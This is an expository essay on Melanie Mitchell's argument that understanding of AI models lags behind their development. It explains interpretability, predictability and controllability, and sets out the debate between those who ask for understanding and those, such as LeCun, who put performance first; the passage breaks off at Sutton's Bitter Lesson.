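# Melanie Mitchell's argument that understanding of AI lags behind its development, and the case for interpretable and predictable models

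## What it means to understand, predict and control an AI model

Most AI models in use today are neural networks, which learn their abilities from examples, whereas older software followed instructions written by a programmer. These networks now hold conversations, write code and prove theorems, but their makers have only a limited grasp of how they do these things and when they will fail. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who works on AI, cognitive science and complex systems, argues that the abilities of AI models have grown faster than anyone's knowledge of them. She made this argument most recently in her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Some people conclude from arguments like hers that developers should build models whose workings people can read and whose behaviour they can foresee. Others think that performance should come first and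 that careful testing can substitute for understanding. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they do not always mean the same thing by "understanding".

### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a list of numbers that stands for each word in a sentence. Each layer multiplies, adds and transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, and the last layer produces the answer. The adjustable numbers in this calculation, mostly multipliers, are the network's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion of them.

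The large language models behind chatbots are first trained to predict the next word. Given a fragment such as Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" a very low one. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6.

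Training consists of changing the parameters, a little at a time, so that the loss falls. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule in one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) is the list of all the parameters at step t, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, holds one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 2.00, its entry in the gradient is 3, and the learning rate is 0.01, then its new value is 2.00 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.97. The back-propagation algorithm computes the gradient for all the parameters together, and the training program repeats the step on fresh text for weeks or months. Nobody decides what any single parameter should stand for during this process.

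The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. For mathematics and code, a computer can often check the answer, and the result can serve as the reward. The report also notes that, throughout this process, the quantity that training improves captures only part of what developers want, so a model that predicts the next word well may still give inaccurate or unhelpful answers.

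### Why access to the weights is not enough

Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value in a network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, not opacity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts networks with brains, which nobody can measure or replay so completely. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, calls networks structurally transparent but still considers them black boxes.

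Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and compares the people who study them to natural scientists, who observe, conjecture and test. A researcher who finds that the eighty-billionth weight equals 0.013 learns almost nothing, because a network spreads what it has learned over many neurons.

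Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves. The researchers had access to every weight from the start, but they worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

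### Four things that "understanding AI" can mean

A person who says that nobody understands these models may be complaining about the lack of a *theory of training*, an explanation of why the procedure above works at all. From classical statistics, one would expect a model with far more parameters than it seems to need to do badly on new data, but large networks often do better than small ones. Some pieces of a theory exist, such as scaling laws, which relate the loss to the amount of data, computing power and parameters. Developers can use these laws to forecast the final loss of an expensive training run before they pay for it, but they cannot tell from that forecast alone which tasks the model will manage.

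The complaint may instead be about *mechanism*, the computation a particular model performs. The researchers eventually worked this out for the clock-arithmetic network without a general theory of why training works. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and the study of mechanism to biology. They add a "psychology" of models, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. The part of this that matters most to users is *knowledge of capability*, meaning what a model can and cannot do, and much of it can come from watching the model work.

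Their scheme leaves out the meaning of test scores, which much of the public argument is about. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and a higher score directly shows only that a model got more of those items right. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) invent two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of stored observations and gets 83% of the test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP is better judged by score alone, but it has no answer for a time missing from its table, while EQUATION still gives a reasonable one.

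Some disagreements about understanding AI turn out to be smaller when these meanings are kept apart. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked a group of researchers why the field had made no progress towards understanding deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. Kyunghyun Cho replied, "What do we not understand about deep learning?" He and Andrew Gordon Wilson then listed advances, nearly all of them in the theory of training. Mitchell, asked in the same survey which big problems the field should work on, named better evaluation of capabilities and the study of mechanisms. Her answer is compatible with theirs. The contributors did disagree about the state of theory, since Zachary Lipton thought it had not even caught up with the deep learning of 2014.

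*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) treats the question of whether a model *itself* understands anything as separate from what people understand. Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer surveyed the debate over that question in 2023. The Santa Fe Institute introduced their paper with the example of the word "tickle", which ChatGPT can use correctly in a sentence without ever having felt the sensation. Findings about mechanism can serve as evidence in the debate, but they need not settle it. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but disagree about which better understands falling objects, because one thinks understanding consists of test performance and the other looks to internal structure.

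### Interpretability, predictability and controllability

In ordinary speech, people don't clearly separate understanding a machine from knowing what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked a small sample of 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Technical usage separates the ideas. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) has separate headings for controllability, explainability and predictability.

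*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The term also refers to research that seeks this understanding. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of that research that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity.

*Predictability* is how well people can say in advance where a model will succeed and where it will fail. It does not require them to foresee the exact output. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One gets worse as roads become more winding, another gets worse as fog thickens, and two fail in no easily found pattern. Passengers in the car that handles fog badly can check for fog before they set off, while passengers in the last two have little more than the average to go on.

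*Controllability* is how reliably people can change or limit a model's behaviour as they intend. It includes stopping the model, overruling a decision and correcting a fault.

Being able to understand, predict or control something does not guarantee being able to do the other two. Someone who has never opened a thermostat can predict that the heating will come on when the room falls below the set temperature, and can control it by turning the dial. But this knowledge comes from ordinary conditions and can fail in others. If somebody puts a lamp beside the thermostat, the room will go cold, and only someone who knows there is a temperature sensor inside the box would predict this. People understand the tides and can easily predict them, but cannot stop them.

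A program can be easy to read and still surprise its author. Consider one that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A child can follow these instructions. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. This difference isn't apparent from the instructions, and the practical way to discover it is to run the program.

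People disagree about how much control is possible over an AI model without understanding or predicting it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that humans cannot control AI without transparency, and cites as proof the recruitment tool that Amazon halted in 2018 because it discriminated against women. The example supports a weaker claim, since halting the tool was itself a crude form of control. Transparency would have helped Amazon find the fault sooner, or remove it and keep the rest of the tool. An AI Standards Hub entry on a standard for controllability argues nearly the opposite, that the means of control matter more when a full explanation is lacking, because behaviour is then uncertain. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes prediction a condition of effective control, which seems right for most purposes, because even someone who can stop a model without understanding it has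 to know when to stop it.

### Two models, the same loan decisions

Suppose that a bank decides on loans with three rules:

1. Refuse anyone who has missed a loan payment in the past year.
2. Refuse anyone whose yearly repayments would exceed a third of yearly income.
3. Approve everyone else.

The bank also has a large neural network that uses forty facts about each applicant. The rules and the network made the same decision on all 10,000 past applications, so they are equally accurate on those cases. Whether rules can match a network's accuracy in real cases is a separate dispute. What can a reader know in advance about each?

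A new applicant earns 30,000 a year, would repay 9,000 a year and has missed no payments. A reader of the rules can tell that the bank will approve the application, and that it would still approve at an income of 27,000 but not at any lower income. To learn what the network would decide, the reader can enter the application, see the result, and then try lower incomes one at a time.

The network's record does support a statistical prediction. If new applicants come from the same population as the old ones, 10,000 agreements with the rules and no exceptions justify 95% confidence that the network departs from the rules in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. (For n cases without an exception, the bound is roughly 3/n.) This is strong evidence, obtained without looking inside the network, but the prediction may fail if the population changes. For example, training may have tied the network's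 decisions to postcode, because the applicants in the old files who could not afford their repayments all lived in certain districts. If a developer then builds expensive flats in one of those districts, the rules will approve the well-paid newcomers and the network will reject them. The 10,000 files contain no case that would have revealed this difference.

The rules can go wrong too. Suppose the application form lets people leave the box for missed payments blank, and the bank's software treats a blank as zero. Applicants with no credit history then pass the first rule, which its author never intended. But the rules are only three lines long, so there are few places to look for such a mistake, and a colleague who asked about blank boxes could have found it before any of these people applied.

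The written rule is also easier to control. The bank can tighten the limit from a third of income to 30% by editing one number, and it knows that this affects only applicants without missed payments whose repayments fall between the two limits. Making the same change to the network would require retraining it, which shifts parameters throughout the calculation and may alter decisions the bank meant to leave alone. The bank can still control the network in blunter ways, such as switching it off or sending every loan above a certain size to a human officer.

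The rule list is an *inherently interpretable model*, a model built so that people can follow its reasoning directly. Short decision trees and simple linear formulas are other examples. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), "interpretability" may have first referred to designing such systems. The bank would need a *post hoc explanation* for the network, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One well-known method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained and reports which inputs counted most.

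Suppose an analyst tries to explain the network as a whole by searching for the shortest list of rules that reproduces its 10,000 decisions. The analyst may well find the bank's own three lines. Those lines are necessarily a correct account of the rule list, because they are the model, but they are only a conjecture about the network. If the network really relies on postcodes, the conjecture is false, even though it fits every file. Alex Smola, another contributor to the survey by Goldblum and colleagues, accepted simple stand-ins of this kind as long as nobody starts to take them for the truth.

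Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but Mitchell and Cho both warned in the survey that these reasons may have nothing to do with the process that produced the answer. If a bank replaced its network with a chatbot and asked the chatbot why it had refused a loan, the bank would get a fluent explanation but would need another way to check whether it was true.

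## Mitchell's argument, step by step

In 2023, Goldblum and colleagues surveyed seven researchers with six questions, and Mitchell answered three. She named the big problems the field should work on, gave her view of interpretability, and discussed whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are the way forward. She did not answer the questions about why the field had not come to understand deep learning or whether it was moving beyond academic benchmarks. Her account of why understanding lags came later, in a 2025 conference keynote and in an essay and an interview in 2026.

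### The answers of 2023

Mitchell listed four problems and added that some people were already working on them:

1. *Reasoning about abstract concepts.* Her example was ARC, a collection of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People could solve many of these puzzles, and no AI system came close.
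2. *Common sense that joins vision and language.* Models that worked with both made errors no human would make.
3. *Better evaluation.* A fixed test, reported as a single average, gives too little insight into what a model can do and into its robustness, meaning how steady its performance stays when a task changes in ways that should not matter. She also warned against giving models tests designed for people, and suggested working with psychologists who study young children and animals.
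4. *Mechanistic interpretability.* She expected knowledge of mechanisms to reveal capabilities and limitations that nobody could discover from behaviour alone.

The first two items are about what models could not do, and the other two are about what people could not find out. Her example for the first item soon became outdated. Shortly after a 2024 ARC competition, OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of a set of ARC puzzles, as Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote. Her later argument rests mostly on the last two items, which do not depend on models being weak.

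Mitchell said that the community needs to solve the problem of making deep learning interpretable, because otherwise nobody can properly judge how robust and trustworthy AI systems are. She did not predict whether it would ever be solved. Her answer about transformers depended on the goal. For something like human-level intelligence, she thought they lacked, or barely had, several things that people have, such as a long-term memory of their own experiences and the ability to choose what to learn from.

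The other contributors were less sure that interpretability was necessary or even possible. Preetum Nakkiran expected researchers to find some readable structures inside networks, but he did not think anyone would ever write a program by hand, without using data, that performs nearly as well as the best language models. Max Welling thought people might have to live with systems whose reasoning is too foreign for them to follow. He considered this unacceptable for decisions that affect people's lives but tolerable for predicting the stock market. He would generally settle for a way to certify a model for a particular use, since he boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works.

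Kyunghyun Cho compared AI models to drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose exact mechanism nobody knows, because randomised trials have shown that they work for a defined condition in a defined population. He believed that developers could deploy AI on the same basis. But he conceded that knowing a drug's mechanism helps people guess which other conditions and populations it will suit, which makes trials easier and surprises rarer. This brings him fairly close to Mitchell, because people use chatbots for purposes that no trial defined beforehand.

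Andrew Gordon Wilson denied that deep learning is especially hard to interpret. He finds the design of many image-recognition networks intuitive, for example because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. But people choose that design, and Mitchell's concern is with what a network learns afterwards. Zachary Lipton criticised interpretability research. He said that researchers promise trust or fairness and then deliver scores with no clear connection to either, and that studies of whether such methods help people in realistic settings have had overwhelmingly negative results. In his view, companies often use the methods to placate customers. He added that sceptics avoid reviewing papers on these methods, which leaves the reviewing to people who already approve of them.

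The researchers agreed more widely that benchmarks needed work. Alex Smola called benchmarking a mess and compared it to the controversies over human intelligence tests. Cho blamed laziness for the simple right-or-wrong scoring of most tests, since better methods are harder to develop. It seemed to Nakkiran that companies had been examining their models' failures in more detail for some time, because anyone who deploys a product has to. Lipton observed that researchers used to run hundreds of models on one benchmark and now run one model on hundreds of benchmarks, so each score matters less as a goal in itself. Welling thought solid benchmarking keeps the field honest, but wanted richer measures.

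Wilson defended benchmarks most warmly. He thought the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He wanted new benchmarks because models had nearly solved the old ones, but he said that good scores on the old ones had served as a proxy for good performance on related problems. Mitchell has since written that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world. Both claims can be true if "related problems" means other tests and "the real world" means places such as hospitals and law offices, but Wilson's claim gives more reason to trust a high score.

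On the question Mitchell left unanswered, Nakkiran said that engineers' good intuitions about design choices are evidence of partial understanding, and that people built bridges long before they had a full theory of solid mechanics. Lipton thought earlier methods had only seemed better understood, because their success depended on features that experts picked by hand, and no theory explained how to pick them. In deep learning the network finds the features itself, which has made the old gap in the theory visible.

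### Alien intelligences

Mitchell gave her keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (2025), at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had compared the arrival of ChatGPT to that of a space alien who could talk to people in an eerily human way. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank replied, in effect, that his field had long studied aliens in the form of babies. Building on this comparison, Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists cannot assume that a correct response comes from the process an adult human would use, so they have learned to design experiments that rule out other explanations. Mitchell summarizes how AI researchers can do the same in six principles.

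Her favourite illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny, unintended changes in people's expressions. Pfungst learned this without knowing anything about the horse's brain. Mitchell's method therefore starts with behavioural experiments, which can reveal a good deal about mechanism.

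She still wants people to look inside the models. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her what she hoped people would understand about AI in five years. She named mechanistic interpretability, which she hoped would show what models can and cannot do, what mistakes they are likely to make, and perhaps how to fix them. Strogatz said this reminded him of her work with the physicist James Crutchfield in the 1990s, and she agreed, though she had not quite made the connection herself.

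### Explaining an evolved machine

That early work, on cellular automata, is simple enough to follow from beginning to end, which nobody can yet do for a language model. The kind of cellular automaton used is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which all update together in steps. A single table, the same for every cell, gives a cell's next value based only on its current value and those of its near neighbours. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das worked mainly with 149 cells joined in a ring, and counted three neighbours on each side. A cell and its six neighbours can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so the table has 128 entries.

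The task was to decide whether the ring started with more 1s or more 0s. Within 298 steps, every cell had to become 1 if there were more 1s, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary program would count the 1s, but nothing in a cellular automaton has access to the whole ring. The obvious rule table, which gives each cell the majority value among the seven cells in its neighborhood, scored zero because it produces solid blocks of 1s and 0s that then never change.

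The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on evolution, to search for a better table. It started with 100 random tables and tested each on 100 starting rows. It kept the best 20, made 80 new ones by splicing pairs of these and flipping a few entries at random, and repeated the process for 100 generations. They ran this search 300 times. Like training a neural network, the search produced a method that nobody had designed.

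In 280 of the 300 runs, the search ended with a *shortcut*, an unintended regularity in the data that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. One such table spread any block of at least eight 0s over the whole ring, and turned everything to 1 if there was no such block. Long blocks of 0s are more common when 0s are in the majority, and tables of this kind typically scored about 90% during the search. On harder rows, with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, this table scored 66%. On hard rows of 999 cells it scored 50%, the same as guessing, because a long row is likely to contain such a block whichever digit is in the majority. Another 11 runs produced tables that gave the same answer almost every time. Only nine runs produced a more reliable method, and the best of these tables scored 78% on the hard rows of 149 cells and 73% on those of 999.

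Crutchfield and colleagues could read every entry of this table, but they said that using the entries to explain the method would be like using the motion of electrons to explain how a pocket calculator computes square roots. Instead, they plotted the row over time and removed the regular patches, which were all 0s, all 1s, or a checkerboard of 0s and 1s, leaving the boundaries between them. These boundaries moved at fixed speeds and changed in fixed ways when they met, so the researchers called them particles.

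Suppose the ring has settled into a patch of 100 zeros and a patch of 49 ones. The boundary between them stays still at one of the two places where they meet. At the other, a checkerboard patch opens up, with one edge moving into the ones and the other into the zeros, each at one cell per step. This compares the sizes of the two patches, because the edge crossing the smaller patch reaches the still boundary first. Here the ones are gone after 49 steps, and the edge that crossed them hits the still boundary. The collision produces a new edge, which moves back through the checkerboard at three cells per step and turns it into zeros. The other edge of the checkerboard is 98 cells ahead by then and still moving away at one cell per step, so the new edge catches it after another 49 steps. The whole ring is now 0, which is the right answer.

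The particles also explained mistakes. In another of the nine successful tables, the two patches shrink at different speeds. One row with slightly more ones than zeros settled into 85 ones and 64 zeros, but the ones disappeared first, after about 85 steps, so the automaton gave the wrong answer. Anyone who knows the speeds can work out which arrangements will cause this error.

To check how much this account left out, Crutchfield and colleagues built a simulation that used only the particles' speeds, their collisions, and how often each kind appeared once the row had settled. They used it to predict the success rates of the best table and five of its evolutionary ancestors. The predicted and measured rates for the best table were both 77.5%. The least accurate prediction was 74.7% for a table that scored 69.1%, and they traced the error to a long-lived pattern missing from their list.

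This strongly supports the idea that people can predict when a system will fail if they know its mechanism. It is weaker support for the claim that they need such knowledge, because a test on longer rows was enough to expose the shortcut. Analyzing the particles also explained the failures and made it possible to foresee particular ones. Success with 128 table entries is not much evidence about whether the same approach can work on a network with billions of parameters.

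### The premises and the conclusion

Mitchell has not written her argument as a list. Below, "stated" marks a step she asserts in the keynote essay, in The Yale Review or in the interview, and "reconstruction" marks a step the argument needs but that she does not put in these terms.

1. People are putting AI systems to use in all areas of life, so they need to know what they can trust these systems to do and how closely to supervise them. (Stated.)
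2. Benchmark scores rarely predict a system's capabilities in the real world. (Stated.)
3. Experience with people does not fill the gap. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but AI models have *jagged intelligence*: they do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on others like them. (Stated.)
4. Controlled experiments and the study of mechanisms would give better grounds for judging where a model will succeed and fail. (Stated.)
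5. Researchers do too few such experiments, and mechanistic interpretability is still in its infancy. (Stated.)
6. Capabilities are growing faster than this kind of research. (Reconstruction.)
7. People are able to grasp the mechanisms, at least in outline. (Reconstruction.)

*Conclusion:* People do not know enough about the AI systems they are using, and researchers need to study these systems more rigorously. (Stated.) Unless they do, the gap between capability and understanding will grow. (Reconstruction.)

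Much of Mitchell's argument depends on the claim that benchmark scores rarely predict real-world ability. As one example, she cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems have beaten doctors on medical imaging benchmarks. She explains that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. The example is evidence against predicting the fate of a job from performance on one task. It does not show that the scores failed to predict real-world ability at the task itself, so the broader claim needs other kinds of evidence, some of which comes from her own experiments.

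Mitchell said in 2023 that mechanisms would reveal things nobody can learn from behaviour, which is a stronger claim than her argument needs. Pfungst worked out what Clever Hans was doing from behaviour alone, and Mitchell's keynote essay recommends behavioural experiments for clues about mechanism. Her argument still works if behavioural experiments and research on internal mechanisms are two ways of getting the same knowledge and researchers have neglected both.

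Mitchell does not measure how fast understanding is growing, and it is unclear what unit she could use. In The Yale Review, she claims more modestly that it is unclear whether anyone is much closer to knowing what kind of intelligence these systems have and what they can do in practice. This is compatible with steady progress in interpretability. The claim that understanding lags behind development comes from comparing this uncertainty with the rapid rise in what models can do, which she acknowledges. In Quanta Magazine, she and Strogatz discussed how an AI model had recently solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. She called the way it combined two areas of mathematics creative, but pointed out that people do not know how many wrong paths the model tried or how it recognised the right one, and that too few researchers are trying to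 find out.

Strogatz called Mitchell's hope of understanding the mechanisms "very sweet and very old school", and doubted that human minds could keep up as the systems grow. Welling had raised a similar doubt in 2023. Mitchell answered that people do science partly because they are driven to understand things, like small children who keep asking why. This explains why she would keep trying, but it gives no reason to expect success. It also shows that she values understanding for its own sake, apart from safety or reliability. She told Strogatz that when she once asked a panel on AI in science whether AI would contribute to human understanding of the world, the panellists replied, "Why should we care about that?"

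### Why she thinks understanding has fallen behind

In her NeurIPS keynote abstract, Mitchell suggests that models that beat humans on tests struggle on real tasks partly because AI researchers neglect sound experimental methods. She gives several reasons for this neglect in other texts.

The most direct reason that understanding lags behind development is that the field rewards top scores. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that a substantial improvement on the best benchmark result can get a paper into a prestigious conference, and that companies announce new models by citing the benchmarks on which they beat their competitors. A researcher who instead spends six months finding out why a model scored well may have a less impressive number to report, or none.

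Researchers' training is another cause. Most AI researchers have a background in computer science or a related field, and Mitchell says her own department never offered her a course in experimental method. Cognitive science originally included AI, but attempts to program human psychology into machines had less success than neural networks that learn from data. Machine learning then moved closer to statistics, and researchers lost contact with the people who knew how to run experiments on minds.

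Mitchell also argues that AI research discourages replication. Reviewers for AI conferences, where most of the work appears, often describe a study that repeats or extends earlier work as "incremental" or lacking in novelty, and she calls either description the kiss of death. She contrasts this with a long dispute in psychology over whether babies prefer helpful characters. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which one wooden shape pushed another up a hill and a third pushed it down, and the infants nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing shape had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helpful scenes. When they changed where it bounced, the infants' preference changed too. One of the original psychologists answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference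 for the helper.

That took seventeen years, while AI companies release improved models every few months. Mitchell admires the process but does not say how AI research could find the time for it. Other researchers tell her that her negative results are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. This seems a poor reason to ignore a result about a model people are using now, though it is a stronger one when the result is supposed to apply to future models.

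Mitchell defends negative results partly because of her own career. As a graduate student, she and a colleague set out to confirm their adviser's well-known hypothesis and found evidence against it. As a postdoctoral researcher, she failed to reproduce a result by one of her scientific heroes, which led to the work on cellular automata. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, Norman Packard had reported that evolution drove the automata's rule tables towards particular proportions of 1s, which some theorists associated with a capacity for complex computation. The later group found that the best tables had about half 1s, well away from those proportions, and argued that Packard's result came from the way he had set up his genetic algorithm.

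Secrecy about training data makes models harder to evaluate. Mitchell told Strogatz that outsiders do not know what data models have learned from, so they often cannot tell whether a model has solved a new kind of problem or one much like its training examples. Better courses in experimental method would not give outsiders that information.

Her account rests on long experience of the field, not a study of it, and she does not say how much each cause matters. Some of it also applies to other sciences, and she agreed when Strogatz remarked that replication is unglamorous in all of them. The lack of training better explains why AI should be worse in this respect than psychology. In 2023 Cho complained that researchers were lazily maximising their number of publications, which suggests that some people who do not share her doubts about AI share her view of the incentives.

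### What she asks for

In these texts, Mitchell neither accepts nor denies that interpretability must reduce capability. The question hardly comes up because she wants people to find out how existing neural networks work, not to replace them with simpler models. She hopes this research will also show how to correct a model's mistakes, which would make the model more capable. Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, a podcast from about five years before the 2026 interview, already notes that she acknowledges the powerful accomplishments of "black box" networks. The case for inherently interpretable models may draw on her premises, but it also needs others that she has not supplied.

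She does not ask for slower development either. She ends the keynote essay by calling for more rigorous evaluation methods instead of ever harder benchmarks. In The Yale Review she adds that society should decide collectively what AI should be used for. She also writes that people who think of AI as a new tool might regulate its applications as they do medical devices or car designs. Such rules can keep a product off the market until its maker has tested it, so her position could delay particular uses, although she does not draw that conclusion.

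The comparison with tools belongs to a view of AI as a "normal technology". On this view, language models resemble writing, the printing press, libraries and markets, which gave people access to what others had learned and helped them to coordinate. Such technologies transform societies, but gradually. Mitchell attributes the view to other scholars, but she presents it sympathetically and uses its vocabulary in her closing paragraph. The view is in some tension with her talk of alien intelligences. She criticises the habit of treating a model as an individual mind, which makes it seem natural to give the model an IQ test, but her own methods come from the study of individual babies and animals. She partly avoids the difficulty by calling what she wants to investigate "capabilities", a less controversial word. People can run controlled experiments on a thing's capabilities whether or not it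 has a mind.

The choice of metaphor matters most for the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Mitchell doubts this danger, and in 2019 she published a New York Times essay titled "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" In The Yale Review, she attributes the idea of an AI that goes "rogue", with a humanlike drive for power, to seeing AI as an agent. She notes that this picture leads to more aggressive regulation, such as limits on the computing power used for training. She believes that a language model has no self-generated desires or motivations.

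People who fear human extinction from AI often start from the same observation as Mitchell, that nobody knows what these systems have learned. They add that future systems may become far more capable than humans and may pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Mitchell's argument needs neither claim, because unpredictable failures in a hospital or a bank are reason enough to study these models. Her premises do not count against the claims either, since people who understand these systems as little as she says have limited grounds for confidence about what future ones will not do. Her doubts about extinction rest on her views about minds and motivation, and she includes AI's "most pressing dangers" among the things that people still have to understand.

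## The case for putting performance first

Most people who would put performance first see some value in understanding, but they reject the idea that people should hold back a method, or choose a weaker one, because they do not know how it works. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called understanding a good thing in the same text in which he defended methods that nobody could fully explain.

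AI companies stand to gain from this position, but others also defend it, including a materials scientist, a philosopher who writes about medicine, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Some of the sharpest complaints about the lack of understanding have come from researchers at Google, and in 2026 the leaders of some AI companies publicly supported slowing development.

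### Engineering before theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht won an award at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) for an older paper of lasting influence. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

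In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting, but he objected mainly that it was wrong. He pointed out that people had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they have practical importance. If he is right, people who wait for a theory before they build anything may be waiting for one that nobody has a motive to work out.

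LeCun's most relevant evidence was the history of neural networks. Nobody could prove that training a network would end in a solution with low error. LeCun wrote that the field therefore abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they already worked well in many situations, and turned to methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

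This history is a good reason not to demand a theory of training before using a method. It is a weaker reason to do without the other kinds of understanding. LeCun said that attacking the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who helped to found thermodynamics decades after Watt improved the steam engine. But Watt knew what each part of his engine did. He improved on the earlier design because he had worked out that it wasted so much steam by cooling and reheating the same cylinder at every stroke. Developers of language models mostly lack this kind of knowledge about their models, and Mitchell wants people to look for it.

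LeCun's examples are also selective. Nguyen mentions spaceflight and semiconductors, which engineers developed from physics that already made strong predictions. Windows on Theory compares alchemy to cryptography before its modern theory, a less comforting comparison than the steam engine. For centuries many people thought the Vigenère cipher was unbreakable, mainly because they knew of nobody who had broken it. In 1863, Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it. The cipher's good record was weak evidence of its security, because opponents were searching for weaknesses and had no reason to announce any they found.

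In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches are important and wrote, "They speed us up." He said the problem was teaching, because newcomers see whole models working and have no small, well-explained pieces to learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that they wanted better experiments more than additional mathematics, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. They also restored a sentence that Rahimi had left out of the speech because of stage fright. It said that batch normalisation, a widely used trick for rescaling the numbers inside a network, works amazingly well even though nobody understood it.

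They did give examples of problems caused by poor understanding. In two of them, changing the order in which a computer added numbers, which an engineer would normally consider harmless, led training to a very different result. A third, in which a change in rounding ruined a training run, turned out to be an ordinary software bug, and they conceded that it was less serious than the other two. Much like Mitchell, they complained that experiment had come to mean "beating benchmarks".

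The remaining dispute was over how researchers should spend their time. MindBlog (2018) quotes a report in which Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind says that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for helping to explain how the software works. LeCun worried that moving too much effort towards core understanding could slow innovation and discourage people from using AI. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." His worry is reasonable, since explaining old methods takes time away from inventing new ones. But his historical evidence is about the harm of abandoning methods that work, and Rahimi and Recht had not proposed that.

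### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that the main lesson of seventy years of AI research is that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the end, by a large margin.

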